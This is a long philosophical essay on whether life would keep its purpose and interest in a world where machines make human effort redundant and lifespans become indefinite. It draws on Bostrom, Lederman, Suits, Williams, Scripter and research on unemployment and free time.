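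In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's various abilities. Everyone has had such purposes, whether they wanted them or not, because they needed food, rent money or healthy teeth. Bostrom compares these needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives the insect its shape. He wonders whether people without such needs would turn into contented "pleasure blobs" or find some other structure.

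### From losing a job to losing a hobby

If the climber loses only her job as a physiotherapist, her redundancy is shallow, and she still has to train for the mountain and study Nepali herself. Under deep redundancy, a machine could also give her the fitness and the language. Bostrom thinks a few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them, perhaps those of priests, prostitutes and politicians.

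Learning would probably be one of the last activities to become redundant. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom told Johnathan Bi what a machine would have to do to give someone a knowledge of Nepali without study. It would have to read the state of billions, perhaps trillions, of connections in the person's brain and work out what they encode. It would then have to calculate changes that add Nepali without damaging memories or altering personality too much, and physically make them all. Bostrom thinks this is a task for a mature superintelligence. Until one exists, people who want to know something will have to read, talk and practise, so deep redundancy, in which even activities like learning become unnecessary, might come long after the end of paid work.

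The appeal of many pastimes depends more on their usefulness than people notice. Calum Chace, writing about Bostrom's book, mentions shopping, gardening and collecting antiques. Someone looking for the right lamp enjoys the search partly because she wants the lamp. If a machine knows her taste better than she does and can deliver the lamp, she can keep looking, but the search is slightly odd because she no longer needs it to get the lamp.

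Bostrom's most disturbing example is bringing up children. He imagines a robot that teaches and comforts a child better than any parent and never loses its temper. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* concludes that "D.I.Y. parenting", in Bostrom's phrase, would always do the child some harm. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman says that even a loving parent would then be selfish to insist on doing the job, because the parent will sometimes snap at the child and the robot will not.

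Lederman doubts that the case is so clear. Much of looking after someone consists of small things, and the value of doing them for each other might outweigh doing them a bit worse than a machine would. Bostrom himself told Bi that relationships are among the more plausible places for purpose to survive. A child has a bond with a particular parent, and replacing that parent with a robot would break it even if nobody could tell the difference. That seems right for a six-year-old, but less obviously so for a newborn, who has hardly any bond yet and whom the robot could raise from the first day. Chace also worries that parenting would fill only a small part of a very long life.

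### What the pessimists think would be missing

People who dread this future often say that life would lose its meaning. They have at least five different losses in mind, some much more serious than others.

One possible loss is discovery. Lederman grew up admiring the polar explorers Amundsen and Scott, and he came to think that finding something out was one way for a life to go well. But only one person can be the first to find something, and machines might leave nothing to discover in mathematics and science, just as explorers left few unknown places on Earth. He now thinks this matters less than he once did. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think any worse of Fleming's life, because he still saved all those people. Lederman infers that the value was in what the discovery brought about, not in being first.

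The example does not quite settle the question, because the alien means only that Fleming was not the first in the universe to discover penicillin. He was still the first on Earth, where nobody else had it to give. In a solved world, a mathematician would know that the proof she was looking for already existed and that she could get it by asking. She could still come to understand it, and Lederman agrees that understanding some truths is good even for people who were not the first to discover them. He finds little comfort in this himself, because he was trained to produce knowledge, not acquire it. The climber has less reason to complain, because other people had reached the top of Everest long before she was born.

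Losing the chance to serve others is more serious. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the factory manager promises that robots will end poverty and free everyone from degrading labour. His engineer, Alquist, answers that there was something good in service and some virtue in toil. Karl Marx went further in his 1844 notebooks, where, on Lederman's reading, he argued that people who produce things to meet one another's needs come to recognise the other person in themselves, and so become fully human. If Marx was right, people could never become fully human without needed work. Miloš Agatonović (2025) raises a similar concern about *Deep Utopia*, because work has traditionally been a means of self-realization.

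Lederman accepts that meeting other people's needs improves the helper's own life, but he thinks the pessimists forget how bad most work is. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who gave up looking for a tolerable job and in 2021 wrote a popular post in praise of "lying flat". Lederman also sees something narcissistic in mourning the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero. This objection is a good reason not to want disease to continue, but it does not show that the helper loses nothing, since a firefighter can be delighted that there are no more fires and still have lost something good.

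Service is also hard to bring back deliberately. The climber can refuse teleportation without harming anyone else. But if she comes across a stranger with a broken leg, a machine could have him in hospital within a second. If she sends it away so that she can carry him down herself, he suffers for longer so that she can have a purpose. People can recreate the challenge of exploring by giving up their own machines, but to make themselves needed, they have to deny someone else a machine's help.

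Some people feel they owe the world a contribution. Lederman's parents hoped he would become a doctor or a lawyer and contribute to society, and he doubts they would know how to be proud of a life spent on friends, art and games. Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks that people who lose paid work today come to see themselves as freeloaders. But this is a weak argument about a solved world. A freeloader leaves his share of the work to other people, and if there is no work to share, he hasn't taken advantage of anyone. If the machines are conscious, though, he may be taking advantage of them. The feeling of owing something could easily outlast the reason for it and might make people miserable, but the sensible response would be to get rid of the feeling.

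John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) worried that automation could deprive people of achievement. In Scripter's summary, an "achievement gap" opens when people no longer play a crucial part in producing valuable outcomes. A radiologist who used to find tumours and now approves a machine's findings faces this gap, even if she keeps her job and her patients do better. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther have since argued that automation can take away the striving as well as the result.

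Achievement seems to depend more on who did something and how hard it was for them than on whether something else could have done it. A climber still takes every step herself, even if a machine could have put her on the summit. Helicopters can already take people up mountains, and people don't think less of those who walk. This argument works better for climbing and chess than for medicine. A radiologist who insisted on reading scans without a machine's help would be putting her patients at risk to give herself something to achieve.

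Even in games, some people cannot ignore that a machine plays better. The Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a computer program, and said that even if he became number one, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. But The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. One of Lederman's readers replied that computers had made world championship matches duller by turning preparation into a technical exercise.

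The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter fears that a superintelligence, however gentle, might be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to cockroaches. Even a perfect game would not fix that. Lederman says this is closest to his own dread. He describes his work as a little backwater of human thought, but he understands enough of what the great scientists and artists are doing to feel part of a joint effort. He would not feel that way if he could not follow the effort at all.

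Most people now alive cannot follow quantum physics, and they do not seem to suffer much for it. But they usually know roughly what physicists are trying to find out, and could have joined them with a different education. A patient superintelligence could explain its work in simple terms, as adults explain their jobs to children, but hearing the explanation would not enable people to contribute. The obvious way to do that would be to enhance their own minds, which is one reason transhumanists are less worried than other people by Hofstadter's comparison of humans to cockroaches.

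### Metz on producing something good

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who has one of the most developed theories of meaning in life, thinks roughly that a life has meaning to the extent that a person uses their reason to engage with what is good, true or beautiful at a fundamental level. He also thinks that the person's orientation towards the good should actually produce value in the world. According to Hammerton, Bostrom acknowledges that a life in deep utopia would lack this crucial ingredient. If human effort is entirely redundant, people can no longer produce value, so their lives would have less meaning, though they would still have some because the theory's other ingredients remain.

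Whether deep redundancy would deprive life of meaning depends largely on what it means to produce value. When the climber cooks dinner for her companions, she causes a good dinner to exist, even though a machine could have cooked a better one. If causing something good is enough, people would still have plenty of opportunities to produce value. If she must make the world better than it would otherwise have been, the dinner hardly counts, and Metz's theory does imply a large deficit. This second reading would also discount some of the work people do today, since a surgeon may save a life that another surgeon would have saved just as well. Most of us would still say that her work has meaning, which is some reason to prefer the first reading.

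Bostrom replies that people could be virtuous and could love and appreciate the good around them, and that deep utopia would give them more good things to appreciate. He asks why this would not be enough. He also proposes a theory that a meaningful life needs an "encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose has to take up a large part of the person's life, and the reasons for it have to come from beyond their everyday existence. A monk who devotes himself to contemplating God would have such a purpose, even if he produced nothing.

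Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but complains that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its competitors. The competitors have some merit. If a woman runs a hospital in a war, and a man who admires her from a safe distance loves what is good about her work as much as she does, her life still seems to have more meaning than his. If so, love and appreciation provide some meaning, but Metz is right that doing something provides more.

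### Bostrom's five lines of defence

Even if lives became less meaningful, they could be rich in other ways. The Independent describes Bostrom's answer to the problem of purpose as "five rings of defence", ordered from the easiest to supply to the hardest.

Bostrom's first defence is pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but says might be the most important single thing in utopia. He suspects that people who sneer at it would change their minds if they could experience it. His next defence is what he calls experience texture, the content that goes with the pleasure. A person might take delight in beauty, in understanding a truth or in admiring someone's goodness, and he points out that some traditional ideas of heaven consist of just this. A machine could supply both the pleasure and the texture to a visitor it had teleported to the summit. It could give her the mind of a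 great painter for the afternoon, and she would see more in the view than an exhausted climber would.

She would still have nothing to do up there. So Bostrom adds activities worth doing for their own sake, such as walking on snow because one likes it. He then adds artificial purpose, which is a goal that people adopt so that they have something to strive for. His example is golf. Getting a ball into eighteen holes serves no need and could be done by hand, so the goal has to include the rule that the player may use only a club. The climber's goal is likewise to reach the summit on foot, so teleporting there would not achieve it.

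Bostrom needs his last defence for people who find all this a bit pointless. He thinks other people and shared traditions could provide purposes that nobody has made up for the occasion. If I care about what you want, and you want me to do something myself, I have a real reason to do it and no machine can do it for me. Spencer Greenberg, who was interviewing him, gave the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be hurt to learn that a machine wrote it, however good it is. Similarly, robots that performed a village's rituals would not be keeping up its tradition.

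Bostrom admits that the simplest version is "a bit hokey", and it sounds even hokier in Astral Codex Ten's description. One person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the second person has to climb it to prevent some unhappiness. The first person agrees to this to give the second a purpose. The need exists only because one person created it to give another something to do, so it is hard to see why it should impress anyone who was dissatisfied with golf.

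More ordinary ties are a better source of purpose. Suppose the climber's mother loved the mountain and asked, before she died, for her daughter to walk up and leave a stone at the top. A machine could put the stone there in an instant, but her mother asked for her daughter to do it. Nobody made up this wish just to give the daughter something to do. It is a fairly small thing to build a life around, but Bostrom hopes there would be a great many such things. He calls them quiet values and compares them to stars, which urgent needs outshine as the sun does by day. Without those needs, people might care much more about honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. This is speculation, though the trouble many people now take over funerals and weddings gives it some support.

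### A utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people in utopia would play games, and he used the word more broadly than most of us do. In his short version, playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The longer version has four parts, and the climb has all of them:

- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on the summit;
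- permitted means of reaching it, such as boots, ropes and an ice axe;
- rules that forbid more efficient means, including helicopters and teleportation;
- an attitude, which is that the player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits imagined a world in which machines provide everything people want as soon as they want it. A man who loves carpentry can have any house he likes without building it, so if he builds one himself, he is choosing an inefficient means for the sake of building, which makes carpentry a game. Science also becomes a game when the machines hold all the answers and someone prefers to work them out. Suits therefore thought games were what made utopia worth living in. But he also imagined that its citizens might come to believe their lives were worthless unless they were doing something useful. In his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in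 which people learn that they have only been playing games, and vanish.

Danaher built on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He defines work as performing a skill for economic reward, and argues that it is bad for most people most of the time, partly because employers have so much control over employees. He wants society to hasten the end of work. He says excellence, community and status are available outside paid jobs, and people would pursue them there if they had the time. He worries more that machines might also cut people off from solving moral problems and discovering truths. He considers two responses. In a cyborg utopia, people merge with technology to keep up. In a virtual utopia, they leave the serious problems to machines and live for games and other low-stakes pursuits, whether or not a computer simulates the setting. Danaher prefers the virtual utopia because he thinks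 the skills and friendships people develop there would be real.

The climb largely supports Danaher. Hardly anyone has needed to reach the top of Everest, yet people have spent years of their lives getting there. Even the race between Amundsen and Scott fits Suits's definition fairly well. Lederman, who prefers the phrase "artificial projects", points out that people already get a lot out of learning the piano or training for marathons, though neither meets anyone's needs.

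A reader of Lederman's essay objected that we watch a high jump to see a human being jump, but we want a painting or a theorem mostly for itself. Lederman answered that people might change what they value in art and thought. They might, and to some extent they already care how a work was made, since a perfect forgery is worth less than the original. But painting pictures nobody wants is lonelier than playing in a chess club. Games may therefore replace achievement for many people but do little for those who wanted an audience.

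Astral Codex Ten doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use a lifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly what she will lift in two years, the contest would mostly come down to who had missed the fewest training sessions. Enhancement makes the problem worse. Our climber can easily rule out teleportation, but at technological maturity she also has to decide whether to allow lungs that work without oxygen, a fear response that she can switch off and a brain that already knows the route. Today she has no choice about most of these things, but in a plastic utopia she would have to set her own physical and mental limits before she could test her ability.

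The climb is still possible. Computers have been able to give chess players nearly unbeatable advice for decades, so the rules forbid consulting them during games. Rules about bodies would be harder to agree on and enforce, but a group of friends could do both.

Some climbers would say a climb doesn't count unless they could die, and a rescue machine that never fails removes that risk. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the machines do not operate. Astral Codex Ten likes the idea but points out that somebody will fall into a crevasse, change her mind and scream for help, so the people who make the zone must decide beforehand whether anyone comes. A safe word would mean she was never in quite the danger she wanted, but without one, a society that could save her with no effort would let her die for the sake of a game. The reviewer suggests that arguing about such rules might itself be a source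 of meaning, since people would still have politics.

### Better overall, and still worth grieving

Lederman concludes that the hardline pessimists are wrong. They think that no other good could make up for the end of needed work, and he thinks that love, friendship and new works of art easily could. People could travel further too. Olympus Mons, on Mars, is more than twice as tall as Everest. He also names one job that a machine cannot take over, which is becoming a particular person, with one's own brand of patience, humour and taste. (In a plastic utopia, a machine could presumably help with that too, and people would have to decide how much help left the result their own.)

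Lederman does not think this should stop anyone from grieving. In the Italian valley where his wife's parents live, the young no longer speak the local dialects, which have separate words for chestnuts at each stage of drying and cooking, and names for every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures. The old people are sad about this, but they do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman expects to feel the same about work, because a change can be good on balance and still destroy something that mattered.

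This attitude seems sensible, but it depends on the claim that the change *is* good on balance, and neither Lederman nor Bostrom explains how to work that out. Hammerton objects that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might compensate for a lack of meaning without explaining how to weigh different sources of value against each other. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether the experiences would be enough to compensate.

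The answer could depend on how we combine the goods in a life, as it did for the blissful being and the playwright. If we add them up, centuries of bliss would probably outweigh the climber's losses, but not if a good life needs a minimum of each. Lederman's judgement therefore holds only if something close to adding is right, or if games and friendship supply enough purpose to meet the minimum. The second option looks more promising because it does not assume that meaning and pleasure are interchangeable. But many people would want more than a minimum, and the theory of value gives little help in deciding where to set it.

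Lederman's case is easier to make if the comparison is with the present. Many people today have hard, dull jobs, lose children to disease and never come close to a purpose that Metz would admire. A post-instrumental world could be much better for them, even if it were somewhat worse for a Nobel laureate. It is harder to show that such a world would be better than one where machines cured the diseases but people kept some of the interesting work.

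### People who had already built a life

Now suppose the woman on Everest is a professional guide. She has spent twenty-five years learning the mountain and getting frightened people down alive. Then the machines arrive, and her clients can reach the summit safely without her. Somebody tells her there are many other meaningful things to do, such as music or local politics.

Scripter thinks this advice misses the point. He grants that work is only one source of meaning among many, and that others may be better. But he argues that meaning is "thick", something people build up over the course of their lives. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that some projects give a person a reason to go on living. Guiding may be such a project for her, while music may not be, and she cannot make it one by deciding to. Other sources of meaning exist, but she may have no way to reach them,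 which Scripter calls the accessibility problem. The habits that made her a good guide might even make them harder to reach.

Scripter distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, from a "meaning wipe", in which a whole kind of role or skill disappears. Automation could cause both at once. A guide who is too old to work can still train younger guides and tell them stories, but if guiding itself disappears, nobody will want to hear how to read the ice. A culture that admires work makes the loss worse, because people in it tend to regard those without work as failures. He supports this with Anne Case and Angus Deaton's research on "deaths of despair" in the United States. They argue that the loss of working-class jobs did more damage by breaking up marriages, communities and routines than by reducing people's income.

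Scripter is right that being told about alternatives is not the same as having them. He allows that some people would adapt, and a rich society could give them decades to do it. The bigger limit on his argument is that he intends it only for the transition. He accepts Bostrom's point that the harms of losing a job may not apply where nobody has had one for a long time. A child who grows up in such a world has no guiding career to lose, and will form attachments to whatever is there. So the argument gives us reason to go slowly and to look after the people who lose most, but it does little to show whether the world after the transition would be a good one.

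The solved world also offers a remedy that Scripter's displaced workers do not have. At technological maturity, the guide could have her attachment to guiding weakened and replaced with an attachment to music. But if her projects make her who she is, this seems closer to replacing her with a different person than to curing her, and she might reasonably prefer to be sad for a while.

### What happens to people who stop working

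Research on people without jobs is extensive and mostly discouraging. In *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. They found psychological problems in 34 percent of the unemployed and 16 percent of the employed. The studies that followed people suggest that losing a job causes some of the difference. Free time did not seem to help much in the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that library loans there fell by about half, although the villagers had more time to read and the library had stopped charging.

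Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, found that retirement, by contrast, increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. The researchers used data on 8,113 older Americans. Because unhappy or unhealthy people may retire early, they used the ages at which people qualify for pensions to isolate the effect of retirement itself. The result is consistent with Danaher's view.

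*Changing Identity* (Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, 2014) found that Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement became more satisfied with their lives, even though they had no job before or after. The likely reason is that society expects the unemployed to work but does not expect pensioners to. If so, a good part of the misery of unemployment comes from breaking a norm, and it would fade in a world where nobody had that norm. Money worries explain another part, and material abundance would remove them.

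Experimenters have also given people money without requiring them to work. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month. They rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in a control group, though fewer than a third of either group answered the survey. In a larger American trial, which Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that those who received the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement disappeared by the second. Neither trial showed that a secure income makes people idle or miserable, but both are limited as evidence about life without work, because the payments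 were modest and temporary and most of the Americans kept their jobs.

The closest research to the climber's situation is about free time. In *Having Too Little or Too Much Time Is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (2021), Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield analysed accounts of a single day from 21,736 Americans. Well-being rose with free time up to about two hours, stayed level, and began to fall after about five. Since people with many free hours also differ from others in other ways, they ran online experiments too. They asked participants to imagine having fifteen minutes, three and a half hours or seven hours of free time every day for at least six months. Participants expected to feel worse with fifteen minutes or seven hours than with three and a half. The drop at seven hours came from feeling unproductive, and it largely went away when participants imagined spending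 the time on things like exercise or a hobby.

That result is encouraging for Suits, since hobbies are mostly games in his sense. But it rests on people's predictions about themselves, and they live in a society that teaches them to feel guilty about wasted afternoons. Keynes, whom The Economist quotes, thought nobody could look forward to an age of leisure without dread, because people "have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". People trained differently might make different predictions.

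All of this evidence comes from a world in which people need one another. A retired American with a new sense of purpose may be looking after her grandchildren or running a food bank. At best, researchers have studied shallow redundancy among a minority of the population. Deep redundancy would take away many of the things people turn to when they stop work. No one has studied people who could adjust their own need to be useful, either.

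Young children may be the closest natural example of people living without being needed for practical work. Nobody depends on a four-year-old to get anything done, and four-year-olds spend most of the day on projects that have no practical point but matter enormously to them. They do not seem to find this empty. But they are also learning, and they expect to grow up to be like the adults they copy, whereas in deep utopia those adults would be playing too.

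## Would a life without end become boring?

At technological maturity, people could repair their bodies indefinitely or move their minds to computers, and might live as long as they liked. A life of games, friends and family that was good for eighty years could still become boring after eight thousand. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that anyone recognisably human would eventually find an endless life unbearable.

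### Williams's dilemma

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek and Leoš Janáček's opera based on it. Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir at 42 and stays 42 for three hundred years. By then she is cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks she became this way because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her.

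The diagnosis relies on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one you have only assuming you will go on living. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, gives the example of dental work, which you may want if you will be alive next year, though nobody stays alive to have it. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up, gives you a reason to stay alive, and Elina has no such desires left.

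Danaher's blog post *Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) sets out two conditions that Williams thinks an endless life must meet to be worth wanting. The person living it must still be me, and the life must satisfy the aims I now have in wanting to survive. Williams thinks no endless life can meet both conditions and stay interesting.

Suppose Elina's character stays the same. Having a definite character means wanting some sorts of experience and not others, so only a limited range will suit her, and given enough time she will get through it all. As Greene points out, this would happen even in a finite life if it were long enough.

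Her character might instead change so much that she always has something new to want. At 5,000 she has no interest in singing, cares about nobody she used to love and spends her days on something the woman of 42 would find pointless. Williams thinks this gives the woman of 42 nothing to look forward to, any more than a stranger's happiness would. He says much the same about a series of lives with a complete loss of memory between them.

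The philosopher Aaron Smuts, as Danaher reports, replies that people already change what they live for as they grow up, and that their old desires overlap with the new ones. This seems right. A six-year-old has no reason to look forward to being a fifty-year-old tax lawyer, but that is no reason for her life to end at six, because at every age she has reasons to want the next few years. Elina at 42 may be unable to get excited about the year 5,000, and it may even be unclear whether the woman living then would be her, but neither point shows that she would ever reach a year not worth living. The more serious worry is that she would stay much the same and run out of things to do.

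### Pleasures that come back

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can do it has no reason to prove it again, so that pleasure exhausts itself. Good food, music and sex are repeatable pleasures. Most people who enjoy a dinner want another one, though not straight away. According to Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a philosophy blog, Fischer thinks Williams wrongly assumed that an immortal would exhaust every pleasure, when people could enjoy the repeatable ones forever if they spaced them out properly.

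Williams could answer that the desire for dinner is conditional. People want to eat well if they are alive, but it would be odd to stay alive for the sake of lunch. Yet plenty of very old people seem to live for small pleasures and do not wish they were dead, though a life made up only of such pleasures would be rather thin. In a later paper with Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin, Fischer distinguishes self-focused desires, which are for one's own experiences, such as the taste of a warm cookie with ice cream, from other-focused desires, such as wanting one's child to enjoy the cookie. A mother who wants her daughter's life to go well cannot finish wanting it, because the daughter keeps changing and so does what would be good for her.

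1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives a scientist's desire to understand the universe as another desire that might never run out. At technological maturity, this is a worse example than friendship, because the machines may already know all of physics and a human mind may be able to follow only a small part of it. Bostrom suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might put off learning some of the answers, saving those mysteries like the last few bottles of a good year of champagne. The mysteries would then last longer, but their number would still be finite.

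### How long does interest take to recover?

In *Against the Tedium of Immortality*, Donald Bruckner (2012) gives three reasons why an immortal human might avoid boredom. People forget what they have done, so they can enjoy it again. Desires often return after a rest, even when people remember satisfying them. And people keep inventing new careers, pastimes and ways of life.

Whether rotating through pursuits would prevent boredom depends on how long interest in each one takes to recover. Suppose Elina has 200 pursuits that she could enjoy, starting with singing, and spends ten years on each. She stops singing after year 10 and returns to it in year 2,000, after a rest of 1,990 years. In general, someone with N pursuits of L years each rests from any one of them for (N − 1) × L years. Elina needs only six pursuits if her interest in singing takes fifty years to recover, but 200 are too few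 if it takes three thousand years.

Danaher doubts that interest would keep recovering. He can imagine someone returning to the same desires a couple of times, but thinks this would become boring by about the thousandth repetition. Elina would take up singing for the thousandth time after 1,998,000 years. If her interest always recovered within 1,990 years, she would be as keen that time as any other. But the recovery might get slower. Suppose it takes fifty years after her first spell of singing and twice as long after each further spell. After her seventh spell, she would need a rest of 3,200 years but get only 1,990, so around year 14,000 she would return to singing before her interest had recovered. To prevent this, people would have to invent more than a hundred new pursuits, and the total she needed would double with every further round. Nobody has lived long enough to show which pattern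 is closer to the truth.

Forgetting could prevent boredom. Greene argues that people get bored when their experiences seem repetitive to them. A diner who doesn't remember eating the same meal at the same table may find it as exciting as she did the first time. He suggests that people should remember the recent past fairly accurately and forget slowly, much as they do now, with close repetitions at least a few hundred years apart. Elina's rest from singing is several times longer than that. Belshaw (2015) argues in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination* that boredom requires a powerful memory and imagination, so creatures who could not look far back or far ahead might escape it.

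Escaping boredom by forgetting can sound like a cheat. *Goldfish Pool Immortality* (2014), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quotes a joke about goldfish who forget everything within thirty seconds and greet a fish they have known for a hundred years as a stranger. If you object that you were not hoping to live like a goldfish, Schwitzgebel replies that you probably were, at least if you imagined staying human. A human brain has some eighty billion neurons and can hold only so much, so anyone who lives long enough with one has to forget most of their life. But people who could live that long could probably also enlarge their memories, and many would want to. Danaher notes that the better people's memories become, the less they can rely on forgetting to keep life fresh.

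Philosophers disagree about this partly because they differ in temperament. Thomas Nagel could not imagine getting bored with life and wondered whether Williams was simply "more easily bored than I". Greene describes someone who walks at dawn, gardens for a couple of hours and drinks a glass of wine at sunset, and he sees no reason why such a person must ever tire of it. Even if Williams is right about restless people, his argument may not apply to people who are content with a quiet routine.

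### Deadlines

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), gives a different reason to think that people need to die. He argues that human values took shape in lives of limited length. People divide a life into stages, and judge what someone does at ten and at seventy by different standards. They understand danger, illness and loss partly through the possibility of death. Above all, they cannot do everything, so they have to decide what matters most. An immortal woman could be a surgeon for one century and a pianist for the next, so choosing surgery would only delay the piano. Scheffler worries that she would no longer value things the way mortal people do, whether or not she was bored.

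In Danaher's account for IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, Scheffler says that Williams's complaint isn't specific to immortality, because a finite life could also use up a person's categorical desires. Scheffler's own complaint is about life without end. It may not strictly apply to people in a solved world, because they could still die in accidents and their energy supply would eventually run out. But people would feel very little pressure from a deadline a billion years away, so the concern remains.

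Greene answers that time can be scarce without death. He imagines a professor who may have lived for thousands of years and may never die. She has fifty years left on her contract and knows that one day she will forget the people she now loves, so she has every reason to use those years well. The example works, but it keeps one of the worst things about death, which is losing everyone.

People would also face gentler deadlines. A parent who misses the year their daughter is four can't get it back, however long they both live. Comforting a friend can't be put off for centuries. Scheffler is probably right that people with unlimited time for everything would care about things differently, but even a very long life would not give them unlimited time for everything. Courage would lose some of what now makes it admirable, since it often involves risking one's life, but people could still risk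 pain, failure or a friendship.

### A mind that keeps growing

Most of these arguments concern people whose abilities stay roughly the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, considered people whose abilities grow. In his blog series "Fun Theory" (2008 to 2009), he asked how much fun there is to have in the universe and whether people would ever run out of it.

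Yudkowsky thinks that a lot of human fun consists of learning. Noughts and crosses stops being fun once a child works out how never to lose, whereas chess can last a lifetime. A more intelligent mind would tire of chess sooner, but it could also play games that no human could follow. Yudkowsky suspects that the range of enjoyable things grows much faster than the mind exploring it. He therefore recommends that people become smarter over time, quickly enough to have new things to learn and slowly enough to absorb the changes. If he is right, the boredom Williams describes comes from having a fixed character, and gradual growth would cure it without abruptly turning anyone into a different person.

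The number of possibilities grows fast. A five-by-five Go board allows about 400 billion legal positions, and the full nineteen-by-nineteen board allows about 2 × 10^170. But most of those positions differ in ways no player would care about. Yudkowsky accepts that new details are not enough, and says a video game with different colours is still the same game. His argument depends on the number of new *insights* continuing to grow, and nobody has shown that it does.

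He also raises a difficulty for his own view. People get used to improvements, so a life may have to keep getting better to keep feeling good. Yudkowsky concludes that if each improvement requires a mind to grow by a fixed percentage, that mind would live for only millennia, even with a galaxy's resources. A mind that began at one kilogram and grew by 1 percent a year would outweigh the Milky Way in under ten thousand years. Minds would last much longer if they needed less and less extra capacity for each new pleasure, or if they could be content with some things staying the same.

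### Feeling bored and leading a boring life

In Bostrom's plastic utopia, anyone who felt bored could have the feeling removed. But Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from leading a life that is in fact boring, and Chace explains that utopians could abolish only the feeling. Chace's example is Peer, a digital mind in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has adjusted himself to be passionate about carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. He previously wrote over three hundred comic operas, and in time his software will switch him to another passion at random.

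Bostrom considers several ways a long life could stay interesting, or at least good. People could gradually adjust their standards of what counts as interesting, and so notice finer and finer differences between works of art. They could also rely more on pleasures that were never very interesting. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he writes that decades of study might use up what a person can get from Shakespeare, but the 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. If people did stop developing, Bostrom thinks their lives might resemble a kaleidoscope, with fixed rules that produce endlessly changing patterns.

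He also points out that life becomes less novel very early. No lecture he gives is likely to interest a student as much as the toy xylophone they got at age one. Few adults think this makes their lives worse than a baby's, because they understand so much more than babies do. So a fall in novelty need not make a life worse, provided the person keeps the understanding and friends they gained as the novelty fell.

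Some people want to get rid of boredom altogether. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people already manage their emotions, for example by avoiding those who make them feel terrible, and that editing emotions directly would continue the practice. It adds that if controlling our feelings took away the unpredictability that excites us, we could edit ourselves not to mind. But this reply would equally justify a life spent staring at a wall. *Against Against Boredom*, written in response, calls eliminating boredom morally objectionable. Yudkowsky had warned that an agent that simply maximised its enjoyment, with no human sense of boredom, would find the best video-game level it could and play it almost forever, stopping now and then only to check for a better one.

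Removing boredom seems to solve the problem only if the person has nothing better to do. Peer has mathematics, music and other people available to him, and with a normal capacity for boredom he would have put down the chisel long ago, so in his case the edit hides a loss. For someone who had exhausted everything she could enjoy, boredom would only cause misery, and removing it would be as kind as giving morphine to a patient whom doctors cannot cure. A hedonist would see no loss in either case. A preference theorist would also have to ask whether the edit removed the second person's wish for variety or just the discomfort of not getting it, because if she still has the wish, her life still fails to satisfy it.

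Greene's fading memory raises the same problem. If Elina lives through the same two thousand years again and again without noticing, she will never feel bored, but her life will still be repetitive. That doesn't make it a bad life, just as the second performance of an opera is no worse for having followed the first. At most, the later rounds add less than the first, and they could still add a good deal if pleasure and friendship count each time.

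A. G. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That would be a strong objection to an elixir that made people live forever with no way to reverse it. But Elina's lasted three hundred years, and she could refuse the next dose. People who can stop whenever they like risk much less by carrying on. They do need some way to tell when their lives are no longer worth continuing, though. Elina could tell because she was bored. Someone who had removed her own boredom might carry on indefinitely without asking whether she should.

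## Would it be good for people to become more than human?

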